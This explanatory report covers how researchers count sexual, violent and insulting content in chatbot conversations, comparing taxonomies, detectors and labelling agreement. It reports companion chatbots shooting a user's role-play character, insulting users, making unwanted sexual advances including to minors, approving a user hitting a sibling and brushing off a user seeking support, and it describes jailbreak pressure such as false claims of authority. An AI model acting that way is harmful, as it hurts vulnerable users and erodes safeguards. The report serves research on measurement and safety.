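# Sexual, violent and insulting content in user prompts and chatbot outputs

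## Who speaks in a chatbot conversation, and what counts as harmful content

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and the characters on Character.AI run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Some conversations with them contain sexual, violent or insulting passages, some written by the user and others by the chatbot. Any measure of how much of this material there is, and how much comes from each side, depends on how one divides up a conversation and what one counts as harmful.

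An invented example shows the difficulty. A user opens a chatbot that plays the captain of a smuggling ship. Before the user types anything, a greeting describes the captain leaning on the rail with one hand near a knife. The user writes that their character has come to collect a debt. The chatbot, as the captain, replies that the last debt collector had to swim home. The user then writes that their character draws a sword, and the chatbot replies that the captain stabs the visitor.

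It is unclear who started the violence. The user's character drew first, but the captain had already made a threat, and the knife was in the greeting, which neither the user nor the model wrote.

### The user, the creator and the company

The user typed two messages. The creator, who wrote the captain and published the chatbot, supplied the greeting and perhaps much more text that the user never saw. A company trained the language model that generated the captain's lines from all this text, and it decided how far the model would go along with a stabbing.

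In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe Character.AI, a site where people publish chatbots for others to use. A creator must fill in a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The site feeds these fields to its language model, and the conversation usually opens with the greeting. Between April and August 2025, the researchers collected the creators' text for 5.76 million chatbots. They studied the 1,468 most popular ones in English and a random 1,000. Violence appeared explicitly in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones, and 8% of the popular ones featured the mafia or another organised crime group. The researchers studied only what creators wrote, not the conversations, and they leave open whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

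The parties to a conversation differ from one service to another. FlowGPT, another site for user-made chatbots, lets people choose which language model to chat with, so the site and the maker of the model can be different companies. Replika offers each user a single companion to customise, which makes the user something of a creator too. On ChatGPT there is often nobody between the user and the company. Where a service does have a party in between, companies use different names for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, while Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, name Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users.

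A chatbot's persona is the character and instructions it receives before the user arrives. (In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a persona is instead a simulated user whom the researchers send to talk to the chatbot.) The model responds to both the persona and the user's messages, but someone who reads the conversation afterwards may see only the messages. When Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots on FlowGPT in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, the site did not show the instructions that creators had written, so the researchers had to ask each character who it was and what it could do with them.

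This is why a chatbot's behaviour can look spontaneous when it is not. Suppose the smuggler captain's creator had written a mild greeting but hidden an instruction to settle every argument with a knife. If the user asked about the cargo and the captain attacked, nothing on the screen would explain why. Such a reply is unprompted output, meaning that nothing in the user's messages asked for it or suggested it, although the creator may have asked for it.

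Some experimental evidence suggests that a persona affects which requests a model refuses. According to *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona were at first more likely to follow harmful requests than the same models without one. Both groups refused more as the conversation went on, and the gap narrowed. The models with a persona also refused harmless requests more often, so a persona does not simply make a model more permissive.

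Users disagree about who is to blame for chatbot replies they dislike. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, some blamed the company, some blamed an inexperienced creator, and others suspected the person in the conversation. One asked another user what they had done to make the chatbot behave that way. Some creators warned in their greetings that they did not fully control what the character might say. Kieserman and colleagues point out that ordinary social media sites host what their users write, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the output, but it does not show where the idea for a scene came from.

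### Turns, sessions and what outsiders can read

A turn is one message by one party, and a session is a whole conversation. The smuggling scene is one session of five turns, counting the greeting. A single violent turn makes the whole session count as violent, so rates per session tend to be higher than rates per turn. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over English conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations.

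Nearly all the evidence comes from sessions that somebody shared, donated or released, and how a session became public affects what researchers can learn from it. Zeng and colleagues used complete conversations from a research release, mostly from a website where people test and compare models. On FlowGPT, users post their own sessions through a "Public Chats" feature. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, taken from Reddit posts and screenshots of Replika from 2017 to 2023. An excerpt typically contains a few exchanges that the user thought worth posting. A user who posted only the last two turns of the smuggling scene would show a drawn sword and a stabbing but leave out the captain's earlier threat.

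### Three things that "toxic" can mean

People often describe a bad conversation as toxic. Zeng and colleagues argue that on the user's side the idea bundles together at least three kinds of behaviour:

- **Directed hostility** is an insult or threat aimed at the other party. Their mild example is a user who tells the chatbot "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake".
- **Pressure on the model to drop its rules** includes false claims of authority and attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, which people call jailbreaking. A user might claim to be a company employee with permission to switch the safeguards off.
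- **Solicitation** is a request for sexual, violent or insulting content. A user might politely ask for a gory battle scene, or for a string of insults that one fictional character can shout at another.

The difference matters because each of the usual tools detects only part of the problem. A moderation classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as sexual content, violence or harassment, can detect a hateful joke but cannot distinguish a user attacking the chatbot from one asking it to write the joke. It also tends to miss users who pressure the model to ignore its rules, since their messages may contain no offensive words. A list of hostile phrases catches "you're useless" but misses a polite request for something vile.

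Zeng and colleagues took 223 user turns that a moderation classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but their own phrase list had not, and used a language model to check whether the content was aimed at the assistant. It was in only 8.1% of the turns, and most of the rest were requests for toxic text about somebody else. At least for this traffic, the classifier's harassment count is therefore a very poor measure of how many users abuse chatbots.

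The three kinds also overlap. A user can insult a chatbot while pressing it for sexual content. Chatbots can be hostile to users too, and Zhang and colleagues report that Replika told one user, "You're a failure". Some hostility is requested by the user. OpenAI says its models should not be abusive by default but should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted. Role-play complicates who is being addressed, because the captain's threat is directed at the debt collector and only indirectly at the person typing.

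### Four patterns in a session

One simple way to describe a session is to ask of each side whether its text contains a given kind of content. Li and colleagues do this for sexual, violent and insulting text separately, writing H for the human and C for the chatbot. (The list in their methods section misprints two of the four labels; their results have them right.) The smuggling scene could have gone any of these ways:

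| Pattern | Label | How the scene might run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | H−/C− | The captain pays the debt and the two discuss the weather. |
| Only the user | H+/C− | The user's character attacks, and the chatbot ends the scene. |
| Only the chatbot | H−/C+ | The user asks about the cargo, and the captain attacks. |
| Both | H+/C+ | The two characters fight, whoever struck first. |

The labels are least informative about who started the harmful exchange in the last row. Li and colleagues merged all the user's messages in a session into one record and all the chatbot's replies into another, then labelled each record. This suits their aim of comparing the two sides' language, but it loses the order of the messages. A session in which the user opens by describing a killing gets the same label as one in which the chatbot threatens the user for ten turns before the user retaliates. They describe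 the pattern as mutual engagement, which seems to us a stronger claim than the label supports. They do acknowledge that merging the text can hide, for example, a user's agreement to something the chatbot has offered.

"Only the chatbot" means that the user wrote nothing explicit, but the user may still have requested explicit content. Two automated tools placed 17% and 23% of 307 public FlowGPT sessions in this pattern for sexual text. Every chatbot in the sample, drawn in May 2024, was tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", a label for sexually explicit or violent material). Choosing such a chatbot arguably indicates something about what a user wants, though some users may have been curious or may have expected nothing explicit until they asked for it.

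Zhang and colleagues sort harmful episodes by who initiated the behaviour and by whether Replika took part in it or only encouraged it. Replika is a "perpetrator" if it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, and an "instigator" if it starts the behaviour and encourages the user to follow. If the user starts, Replika is a "facilitator" when it joins in or helps, and an "enabler" when it approves or does not object. In one of their cases, the user's character fell to the ground and Replika responded by shooting the character. They treat Replika as the perpetrator, which is reasonable because the role-play the user had begun was not violent.

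Other cases are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe a popular challenge in which users handed Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what would happen, and some reported that the chatbot acted out killing with the weapon. The scheme allows only one initiator, even though the user introduced the weapon and the chatbot then used it violently. The scheme also has no category for a character's creator. This omission matters little for Replika, where no third person writes the character, but it would matter a great deal on Character.AI.

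### The dispute over the word "harmful"

A single label can cover things as different as erotic fiction that an adult asked for, a violent adventure story, the abuse of a real person, and material unfit for a child. Li and colleagues state that they looked for explicit language and did not try to judge consent. So when an adult requests a love scene and gets one, both the request and the reply can be counted as harmful content.

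Similar passages can be welcome in one conversation and distressing in another. Kieserman and colleagues compare much of the violence on Character.AI to the plots of romance novels in which a captive falls for a captor. They found more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much, but they also found users who were upset when a family role-play turned flirtatious.

Zhang and colleagues count a chatbot's sexual advance as misconduct when the user shows discomfort, refuses or asks it to stop. They also count any sexual conversation with an underage user, however the user reacts. Both consent and age became issues with Replika. Its erotic role-play was a feature for paying adults, but people who regarded the chatbot as just a friend, some of them minors, reported unwanted advances. The company removed the feature in early 2023 and restored it for selected users a month later.

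Zhang and colleagues also separate actual harm, where a user reports harm or expresses sadness, anger or fear, from potential harm, where the researchers judge that the behaviour could have bad consequences. Most of the disagreement about fiction concerns potential harm. Counting violent passages cannot show whether they are harmful. Li and colleagues cite some research that links aggression in virtual spaces to violence outside them, and other research in which expressing aggressive feelings helps people manage them.

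Company rules on harmful content depend partly on context. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules prohibits sexual content involving minors outright, even when the user supplies the text and only wants it reworked, but allows erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. OpenAI adds further safeguards for users under 18. Applying such rules requires information that the text alone may not provide, above all the user's age. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 in the United States until it announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors.

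Harm can also occur without sexual, violent or insulting language. In one test in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a simulated user expressed guilt about eating and planned to go a whole day without food. Replika credited the user with taking responsibility for a slip-up. The wording is kind, and an abuse classifier would probably not flag it.

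## How sexual, violent and insulting content is sorted into categories

Researchers need a list of categories to count harmful messages. Most lists in use were created for other purposes, such as removing posts from a social network or testing a product before its release. The choice of list matters because a message that clearly breaks the rules of one may not fit any category in another.

### Schemes for posts and comments

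Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, wanted to give content moderators and researchers a shared set of definitions. They drew on the published rules of six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and on a United Nations human rights treaty, proposals from civil society groups and advice from health experts. The result has 13 types of content in four groups. The group called "hate and harassment" contains most of what matters for chatbots:

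- insult
- identity attack
- identity misrepresentation (stereotypes and milder slights about a group)
- sexual aggression
- threat of violence
- doxing (publishing somebody's private details)

The other three groups cover self-inflicted harm, ideological harm such as extremism, and exploitation, which includes child sexual abuse material.

Each type has a list of what qualifies and a list of exceptions. Banko and colleagues avoided words like "toxic" and "hateful" in their definitions because labellers interpret them differently. They cite a study in which labellers who had read Twitter's definition of hate speech scored at best 0.3 on a measure of agreement, where researchers usually want 0.8. Another team used an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks and reached 0.84 on a similar measure.

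The Perspective API, by contrast, centres on a broad attribute called toxicity. The service, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text from 0 to 1. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) applies it to messages that people sent to ChatGPT and to SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation. Toxicity there means an abusive or hostile tone likely to drive others out of a conversation. The narrower attributes include insult (a personal attack), identity attack (derogation over a protected characteristic), threat and profanity.

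The definition of toxicity suits comment sections, where a rude remark can drive other readers away. A conversation between one user and a chatbot has no other readers, so a high score means only that a message resembles remarks that would drive people away elsewhere.

The attributes also overlap. The 2025 study counts a message under every attribute that scores at least 0.7, so "you are an idiot" can count as both toxicity and insult. Adding up the category counts would therefore overstate the number of harmful messages. More seriously for this report, none of the attributes in the study covers sexual content in general. The study cites earlier research on SimSimi in which sex-related topics made up roughly 48% of harmful speech, so a low Perspective count on such a service could leave out much of the harmful content.

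OpenAI's researchers trained its moderation classifier on labelled production data and synthetic examples, as Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues note in *RealHarm* (2025). Zeng and colleagues used labels from a version with 11 categories. Four are harassment, hate, sexual content and violence. Another four are narrower versions of these: threatening harassment, threatening hate, sexual content involving minors, and graphic violence. The other three concern self-harm.

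### Schemes for chatbots

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs standard benchmarks for AI systems. The test is meant to show companies that buy or release a chatbot how it responds to dangerous requests. Five of its 12 hazard categories directly concern sexual and violent material or abuse: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, sexual content and hate. The others include weapons, self-harm, defamation, privacy and bad financial advice. MLCommons uses the same 12 categories in its newer test of resistance to jailbreaking.

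The list has no category for ordinary insults. If a chatbot called its user an idiot, the output would apparently fit none of the 12 categories unless it also referred to the user's race, religion or a similar trait.

The AILuminate benchmark cannot show how often a chatbot produces prohibited content without being provoked, because each test is a single prompt designed to draw out such content, followed by a single reply. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a bad reply is categorized by its prompt. If a prompt asked for sexual content and the chatbot answered with a violent threat, the failure would count as sexual content.

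Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents, selected 68 problematic conversations and derived ten hazard categories from them. They took the standpoint of the company that deploys the chatbot, so the categories include "brand damaging conduct". Violence and toxicity share one category, hate speech falls under bias and discrimination, and sexual content has no category of its own. Flirting by a customer-service chatbot would probably count as an "unsettling interaction", which covers excessively personal replies.

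Both of these schemes judge the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues built theirs for the user's side. It is a lexicon of 92 search patterns in eight categories, which they group into three families:

- **Affective:** profanity, insults, threats and identity hate.
- **Coercive:** jailbreaking, deceptive manipulation such as a false claim of authority, and demanding speech, for example telling the chatbot to skip the apologies and just answer.
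- **Content:** sexual coercion, a category whose patterns also match plain requests for erotica.

Zeng and colleagues took the families from earlier research on abuse of chatbots, jailbreaks and content moderation, then wrote the patterns by hand and tightened them against real messages. The content family has only one member because they ran the lexicon alongside OpenAI's classifier, which already detects other harmful content. The lexicon itself has no category for requests for gore. They acknowledge that nobody has independently tested whether the eight categories are complete or can be cleanly separated.

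The most detailed scheme for companion chatbots comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika. Two researchers began with a codebook based on existing lists of AI harms and found that it did not cover manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity, so they added ideas from research on human relationships. The final taxonomy has 13 behaviours in six categories. The shares below are of about 10,300 harmful instances in material posted to Reddit between 2017 and 2023, and do not measure how common harm is in ordinary use.

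| Category | Behaviours | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading claims | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse, biased opinion | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse, self-harm and suicide | 7.4% |
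| Privacy violations | Actual or implied breaches of privacy | 4.1% |

Relational transgression has no real counterpart in the schemes for classifying posts and comments. For example, one user told Replika they wanted to talk about their feelings, and it replied that it would rather not. Zhang and colleagues class this as disregard. The reply contains no abusive words, but it is hurtful because the user came to the chatbot for support.

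The taxonomy also assigns Replika one of four roles: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. Zhang and colleagues took the distinction between direct and indirect involvement from earlier work on how AI systems influence unethical behaviour, and added a distinction based on who started the behaviour. The same behaviour can therefore appear under different roles. In one role-play Replika brought beer and cocaine, which made it an instigator of substance abuse. In another the user passed it cannabis and it joined in, which made it a facilitator. Zhang and colleagues give frequencies for the behaviours but only examples of the roles, so they don't report how often Replika started the harmful behaviour.

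### Where the boundaries differ

**Erotica and sexual aggression.** Banko and colleagues do not treat sexual material as abuse in itself. Their sexual aggression category covers unwanted advances, unsolicited graphic descriptions and images shared without permission, but excludes consensual pornography and flirting that is neither graphic nor degrading. It also includes descriptions of sexual activity "directed at an individual", with no mention of consent, so erotic role-play with a willing user could qualify on a literal reading.

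Zhang and colleagues would generally leave out the same sexual scene if the user were an adult who welcomed it. OpenAI's classifier has one category for sexual content, so it cannot distinguish welcome scenes from unwelcome ones. The MLCommons list has separate categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, so it distinguishes erotica from crime, but it doesn't distinguish erotica the user welcomes from erotica the user doesn't.

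**Fictional and real violence.** Banko and colleagues do not count metaphor, exaggeration or historical description as threats of violence, but they make no exception for fiction. This is understandable in a scheme for social media, where a threat usually concerns a real person. They call a threat severe if people could credibly believe that the speaker would carry it out, a test that makes little sense for a chatbot playing a fictional character.

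Whether a reply falls into a category can depend on the verbs in the definition. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a reply fails on sex-related crimes if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" them, so a story that merely depicts such a crime need not fail. The definition for child sexual exploitation adds "contain" and "describe", so a story that depicts it does fail. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as physical aggression if it simulates, encourages or trivialises physical harm, so any simulated sword fight counts.

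This category therefore mixes cases that many people would want to keep apart. It includes both Replika shooting a user's character in a role-play and Replika telling a user that it was fine with them hitting their brother with a belt. The shooting is far more violent as text, but the reply about the belt could get a real person hurt.

**Insult and identity attack.** Banko and colleagues quote Jigsaw's definitions, in which an insult is a negative comment about a person or group, and an identity attack is a negative or hateful comment about someone because of their identity. By these definitions, every identity attack would also seem to be an insult. Banko and colleagues try to separate the two by moving slurs, dehumanising language and calls for exclusion into identity attack, and limiting insults to abuse of someone taking part in the conversation. Even so, Li and colleagues found enough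 overlap to merge the two categories when they labelled FlowGPT sessions.

Zhang and colleagues divide the categories differently. One of their examples of "biased opinion" is a message in which Replika called for killing gay and transgender people and other minorities. Under the 2020 typology, this message would be both a severe identity attack and a severe threat of violence. "Biased opinion" can therefore include more severe content than its name suggests, and its rates are not directly comparable with rates of "identity attack".

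**Requested and directed abuse.** A user who asks for cruel jokes about a celebrity has not insulted anyone in the conversation. Banko and colleagues exclude insults about absent public figures, but Perspective and OpenAI's classifier have no such rule. The lexicon of Zeng and colleagues is meant to find hostility towards the chatbot, but some of its patterns are broader. One is the word "idiot" alone, so a request for a story about a village idiot would match the insult category.

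### Three messages under four schemes

Suppose a user sends a chatbot these three messages on different days. The last belongs to a role-play with the smuggler captain.

| Message | Banko and colleagues | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | Zeng and colleagues' lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | Insult, if a chatbot can be a victim | Toxicity and insult | Harassment | Insult |
| "Please write an erotic scene about a married couple." | None | None | Sexual | Sexual coercion |
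| "I'll hurt you, captain, if you don't pay." | Threat of violence, if a character counts as a person | Threat | Threatening harassment or violence | Threat |
| **Harmful messages** | **0 to 2** | **2** | **3** | **3** |

The entries for the lexicon follow from its published patterns. The entries for the other schemes are interpretations of their categories, and a classifier might score any of these messages too low to flag.

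The uncertainty in the first column comes from applying to chatbots a scheme that Banko and colleagues designed in 2020 for people abusing one another online. The scheme requires the target of an insult to be a participant but excludes insults to inanimate objects, and a chatbot is arguably both. Anyone who applies the scheme to chatbots therefore has to decide whether a user can insult one.

Zeng and colleagues also check whether each match is genuine, and they reject fiction and role-play. This would exclude the threat to the captain and reduce the lexicon's total from three to two. The polite request for erotica would probably remain, under a label that suggests assault.

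The user wrote all three messages, so the schemes that cover only the chatbot's messages would count none of them. If the chatbot insulted the user, wrote the erotic scene and threatened the user in character, the MLCommons list would have an obvious place only for the erotica. The list by Le Jeune and colleagues would have an obvious place only for the insult and the threat, under violence and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues would count the insult and the threat, but would count the erotica only if something such as the user's refusal or age made it misconduct.

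### The speaker and the target

Perspective and OpenAI's classifier can score text without information about who wrote it. Researchers who kept the user's and chatbot's messages apart can identify the speaker from the conversation log and report results for each side. The target is harder to identify. In the data that Zeng and colleagues used, OpenAI's labels were based on each message in isolation, so even a human reader with the same information might not know whether "I'll hurt you" was meant for the chatbot, a character or a person the user was quoting.

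A count that doesn't record the speaker can't distinguish an annoyed user typing "you're a failure" to a program from a companion chatbot sending it to a lonely user, though only the second has an obvious human victim. Requests for insults also count as abuse if the target isn't recorded, so a service popular with fiction writers can appear to have unusually hostile users.

The schemes for chatbots solve part of this problem by each covering only one party. The lexicon covers what users say to the chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues cover what Replika does. But Zhang and colleagues put abuse of the user and abuse of other people in the same category, and only the roles in their scheme cover who began an episode.

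These schemes also have no label for text written by a persona's creator, so a threat in the smuggler captain's greeting would normally count as chatbot output.

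## How conversations are labelled, and how far the labels can be trusted

Researchers have four main ways to decide which messages belong in each category. They can have people read the messages, or they can use a list of word patterns, a trained classifier or a general-purpose language model. Most studies combine at least two of these methods because the cheaper ones need checking.

### Four ways to label a message

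Human coding starts with a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples of what does and does not qualify. Researchers read a sample, draft the labels, apply them separately to the same messages, and rewrite the definitions wherever they disagree. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, using logs from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They went from 53 labels to 28 over three rounds of labelling and revision. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many for the team to label by hand, so a language model labelled all of them and people labelled a sample of 560.

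People find long codebooks hard to follow. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, describe a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long. Their annotators tended to choose one category for a conversation when several applied. They also flagged alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules.

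A lexicon, or list of search patterns, needs little computing power, and anyone can see which pattern set off a flag, but it ignores meaning. The lexicon of Zeng and colleagues includes "yes or no" as a sign of demanding speech, so it also flags users who want a text classified and ask for a yes-or-no answer. Pasted books and code also cause false flags. To reduce these, the program accepts most matches in turns of more than 800 characters only if they fall in the first 400 characters or the last 200. This rule removed between a fifth and a quarter of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion.

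A moderation classifier learns from labelled examples to score each message, usually from 0 to 1. The researcher picks a threshold, and every message that reaches it is labelled as containing the type of content being measured. Scores from different tools are not directly comparable. *ShareChat* (2025), which describes a collection of chatbot conversations, counts a message as toxic if it scores above 0.1 on a classifier called Detoxify, while the study of SimSimi and ChatGPT messages uses a threshold of 0.7 on another classifier, Perspective.

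The fourth method uses a language model as a judge. Researchers put the codebook and the message into a prompt and ask for a verdict or a score. Moore and colleagues gave their model each message with the three before it and asked how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 was enough for most labels, but they required 9 for labels concerning harm, accepting more missed cases to get fewer false flags. Unlike a word pattern, a judge can follow an instruction such as "leave out role-play", but its answers depend on the model and the wording of the instructions.

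### How to measure agreement

The simplest way to check any of these methods is to label the same messages twice and count how often the labels match. This raw agreement is misleading when harmful messages are rare.

Suppose two people label the same 100 messages. Both mark the same 2 as harmful and the same 94 as harmless, and each marks 2 more as harmful that the other marks as harmless. They agree on 96 messages. But each marked 96 messages as harmless, so they would agree on most messages even if they had assigned their labels at random. The expected chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.923.

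Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two people filled:

(0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the messages had been harmful and the two people had still disagreed on four, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.92.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two people disagree on 4% of messages. Of their 200 labels, 8 are "harmful", and two labels drawn at random from the 200 would differ 7.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.040/0.077, which is again 0.48. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with more than two labellers and with missing labels.

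Real results can be more extreme. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge chatbot replies in English and in five translations. One judge's safety verdicts on replies about subjects such as finance matched across languages 98.67% of the time, yet alpha was 0.09, because the judge called almost everything safe and rarely flagged the same replies in different languages.

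A low alpha can have causes other than a bad labeller. Both statistics can fall because one label dominates, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report raw agreement. Sometimes the sample contains too few harmful messages to show whether the labeller can recognise them. Whatever the cause, a low alpha is a problem for anyone trying to count rare messages.

The language model in the study by Moore and colleagues did fairly well by these standards. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.566, while the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a version of kappa for several labellers. The model agreed with the researchers nearly as often as they agreed with one another, though neither figure is high.

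### Two detectors on the same messages

Zeng and colleagues made the largest comparison of labelling methods on chatbot conversations. They used the public dataset described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which includes an OpenAI moderation result for every message. They ran their lexicon over the 1,498,473 English user turns and compared its flags with OpenAI's. The conversations date from 2023 and mostly involve models much weaker than today's.

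The lexicon flagged 2.12% of turns. The moderation classifier flagged 3.65%, including 2.58% for sexual content and 1.10% for harassment or hate. Since the lexicon mainly looks for hostility and pressure, the closest comparison is with the harassment and hate labels:

| | Classifier flags harassment or hate | Classifier does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexicon flags** | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 |
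| **Lexicon does not** | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| **Total** | 16,484 | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

The detectors agree on 97.2% of turns, almost always because neither flags anything. Chance alone would produce 96.8%, so kappa is only 0.12. Kappa is low partly because the detectors look for different things.

Both detectors also make many mistakes. To estimate precision, Zeng and colleagues sampled up to 80 flagged turns per lexicon category and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, check them. A flag counted as correct only if the user was speaking in their own voice, addressing the chatbot, and doing what the category describes.

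| Lexicon category | Share of flags judged correct |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 73.1% |
| Threats | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | 39.1% |
| Insults | 30.0% |
| Demanding speech | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 1.3% |

Profanity was flagged most often, at 0.79% of turns, but most of those flags were wrong. After correction, the largest categories are jailbreaking (0.35% of turns) and sexual coercion (0.32%).

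Zeng and colleagues used the same method to calculate a corrected total. They grouped the flagged turns by which detector had flagged them, then multiplied the number of turns in each group by the group's precision. For the lexicon, they used the average precision across categories, weighted by the number of flags in each, which is 39.5%.

| Flagged by | Turns | Precision | Estimated true cases |
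|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| **Total** | **44,999** | | **13,470** |

The raw rate is 3.00% of user turns, and the corrected rate is 0.90%. Even when both detectors flagged a turn, it was usually not an attack on the chatbot. Most of the flagged turns that weren't attacks were erotica and role-play with a lot of swearing.

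About half of the lexicon's correct flags are for pressure on the model or requests for sexual content, so 0.90% is not the rate at which users insult chatbots. Zeng and colleagues call the total "mistreatment" for this reason.

The correction also relies heavily on the judge. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task. But profanity was the only lexicon category in this check, so nobody has audited the judge on jailbreaking or sexual coercion, which account for most of the corrected total. The judge also received only the first 600 characters of each turn, which cut out the phrase that had triggered the flag in 13.2% of the items. Excluding those items raises the estimate slightly, to 0.94%.

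### What the detectors miss

Researchers can estimate precision by reading flagged messages, but to estimate recall they also have to read unflagged ones. Nearly all of those may be harmless, and few studies read many of them.

A researcher on Zeng and colleagues' team read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in 4 of them (13.8%). Three were templates that requested content or applied pressure through role-play, and the fourth was coercion in an explicit role-play. About 1.42 million turns had no flag from either detector. At the same rate, they would include nearly 200,000 missed cases, more than fourteen times the corrected total of 13,470. Even at 5.5%, the bottom of the 95% interval, there would be about 78,000.

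Twenty-nine turns from one part of the data cannot support an estimate like that. They do show that the 0.90% is corrected for false flags but not for missed cases, so the true rate of mistreatment in the broad sense could be much higher.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, used a stronger check for a narrower problem. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations, whether or not a detector had flagged them, for signs of suicide or self-injury risk where the chatbot had not offered crisis resources. When a review of *n* conversations finds no such case, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5%, or one failure in every 200, which is far more informative than a review of 29 turns but does not rule out failures.

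### From social media tools to chatbot tools

The early moderation tools were trained largely on data from social media, where people mostly state their own views. They were therefore likely to miss things in chatbot conversations, where people ask questions and give instructions.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered, using the opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four researchers first labelled the same 720 messages. They agreed 96.11% of the time and found 7.22% of the messages toxic. If 96.11% is the agreement between pairs of labellers, they would agree about 87% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.7.

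To save work, the team then used Perspective to set aside messages with very low scores as non-toxic. In the trial, this shortcut would have missed 1 of the 48 toxic messages. Two people labelled each remaining message, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion. The finished set has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
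| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT, trained on banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| A small model trained on ToxicChat itself | 75.9% | 68.7% |

OpenAI's and Perspective's flags were usually right, but both tools missed roughly 90% or more of the toxic messages. HateBERT flagged so much that only about one flag in sixteen was correct. No threshold allowed either commercial tool to separate the toxic trial messages well from the rest. Training on a few thousand real chatbot prompts helped far more than changing the threshold would have.

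These results matter for any prevalence figure based on a 2023 classifier, including any drawn from the labels in the release that Zeng and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues warned that OpenAI's classifier might have low recall on their data. They collected 110 messages, most of them harmful, that one version of the classifier had not flagged, and tested other moderators on them. OpenAI's next version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Because the messages were selected from those OpenAI's tool had not flagged, the test was especially hard for that tool, and 0.36 is weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary messages.

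Newer moderation models do better on real prompts, but their scores vary widely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives F1 scores on ToxicChat of 51.3 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 72.9 for the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma. It gives two scores for the team's own 8-billion-parameter model, 68.9 and 82.8.

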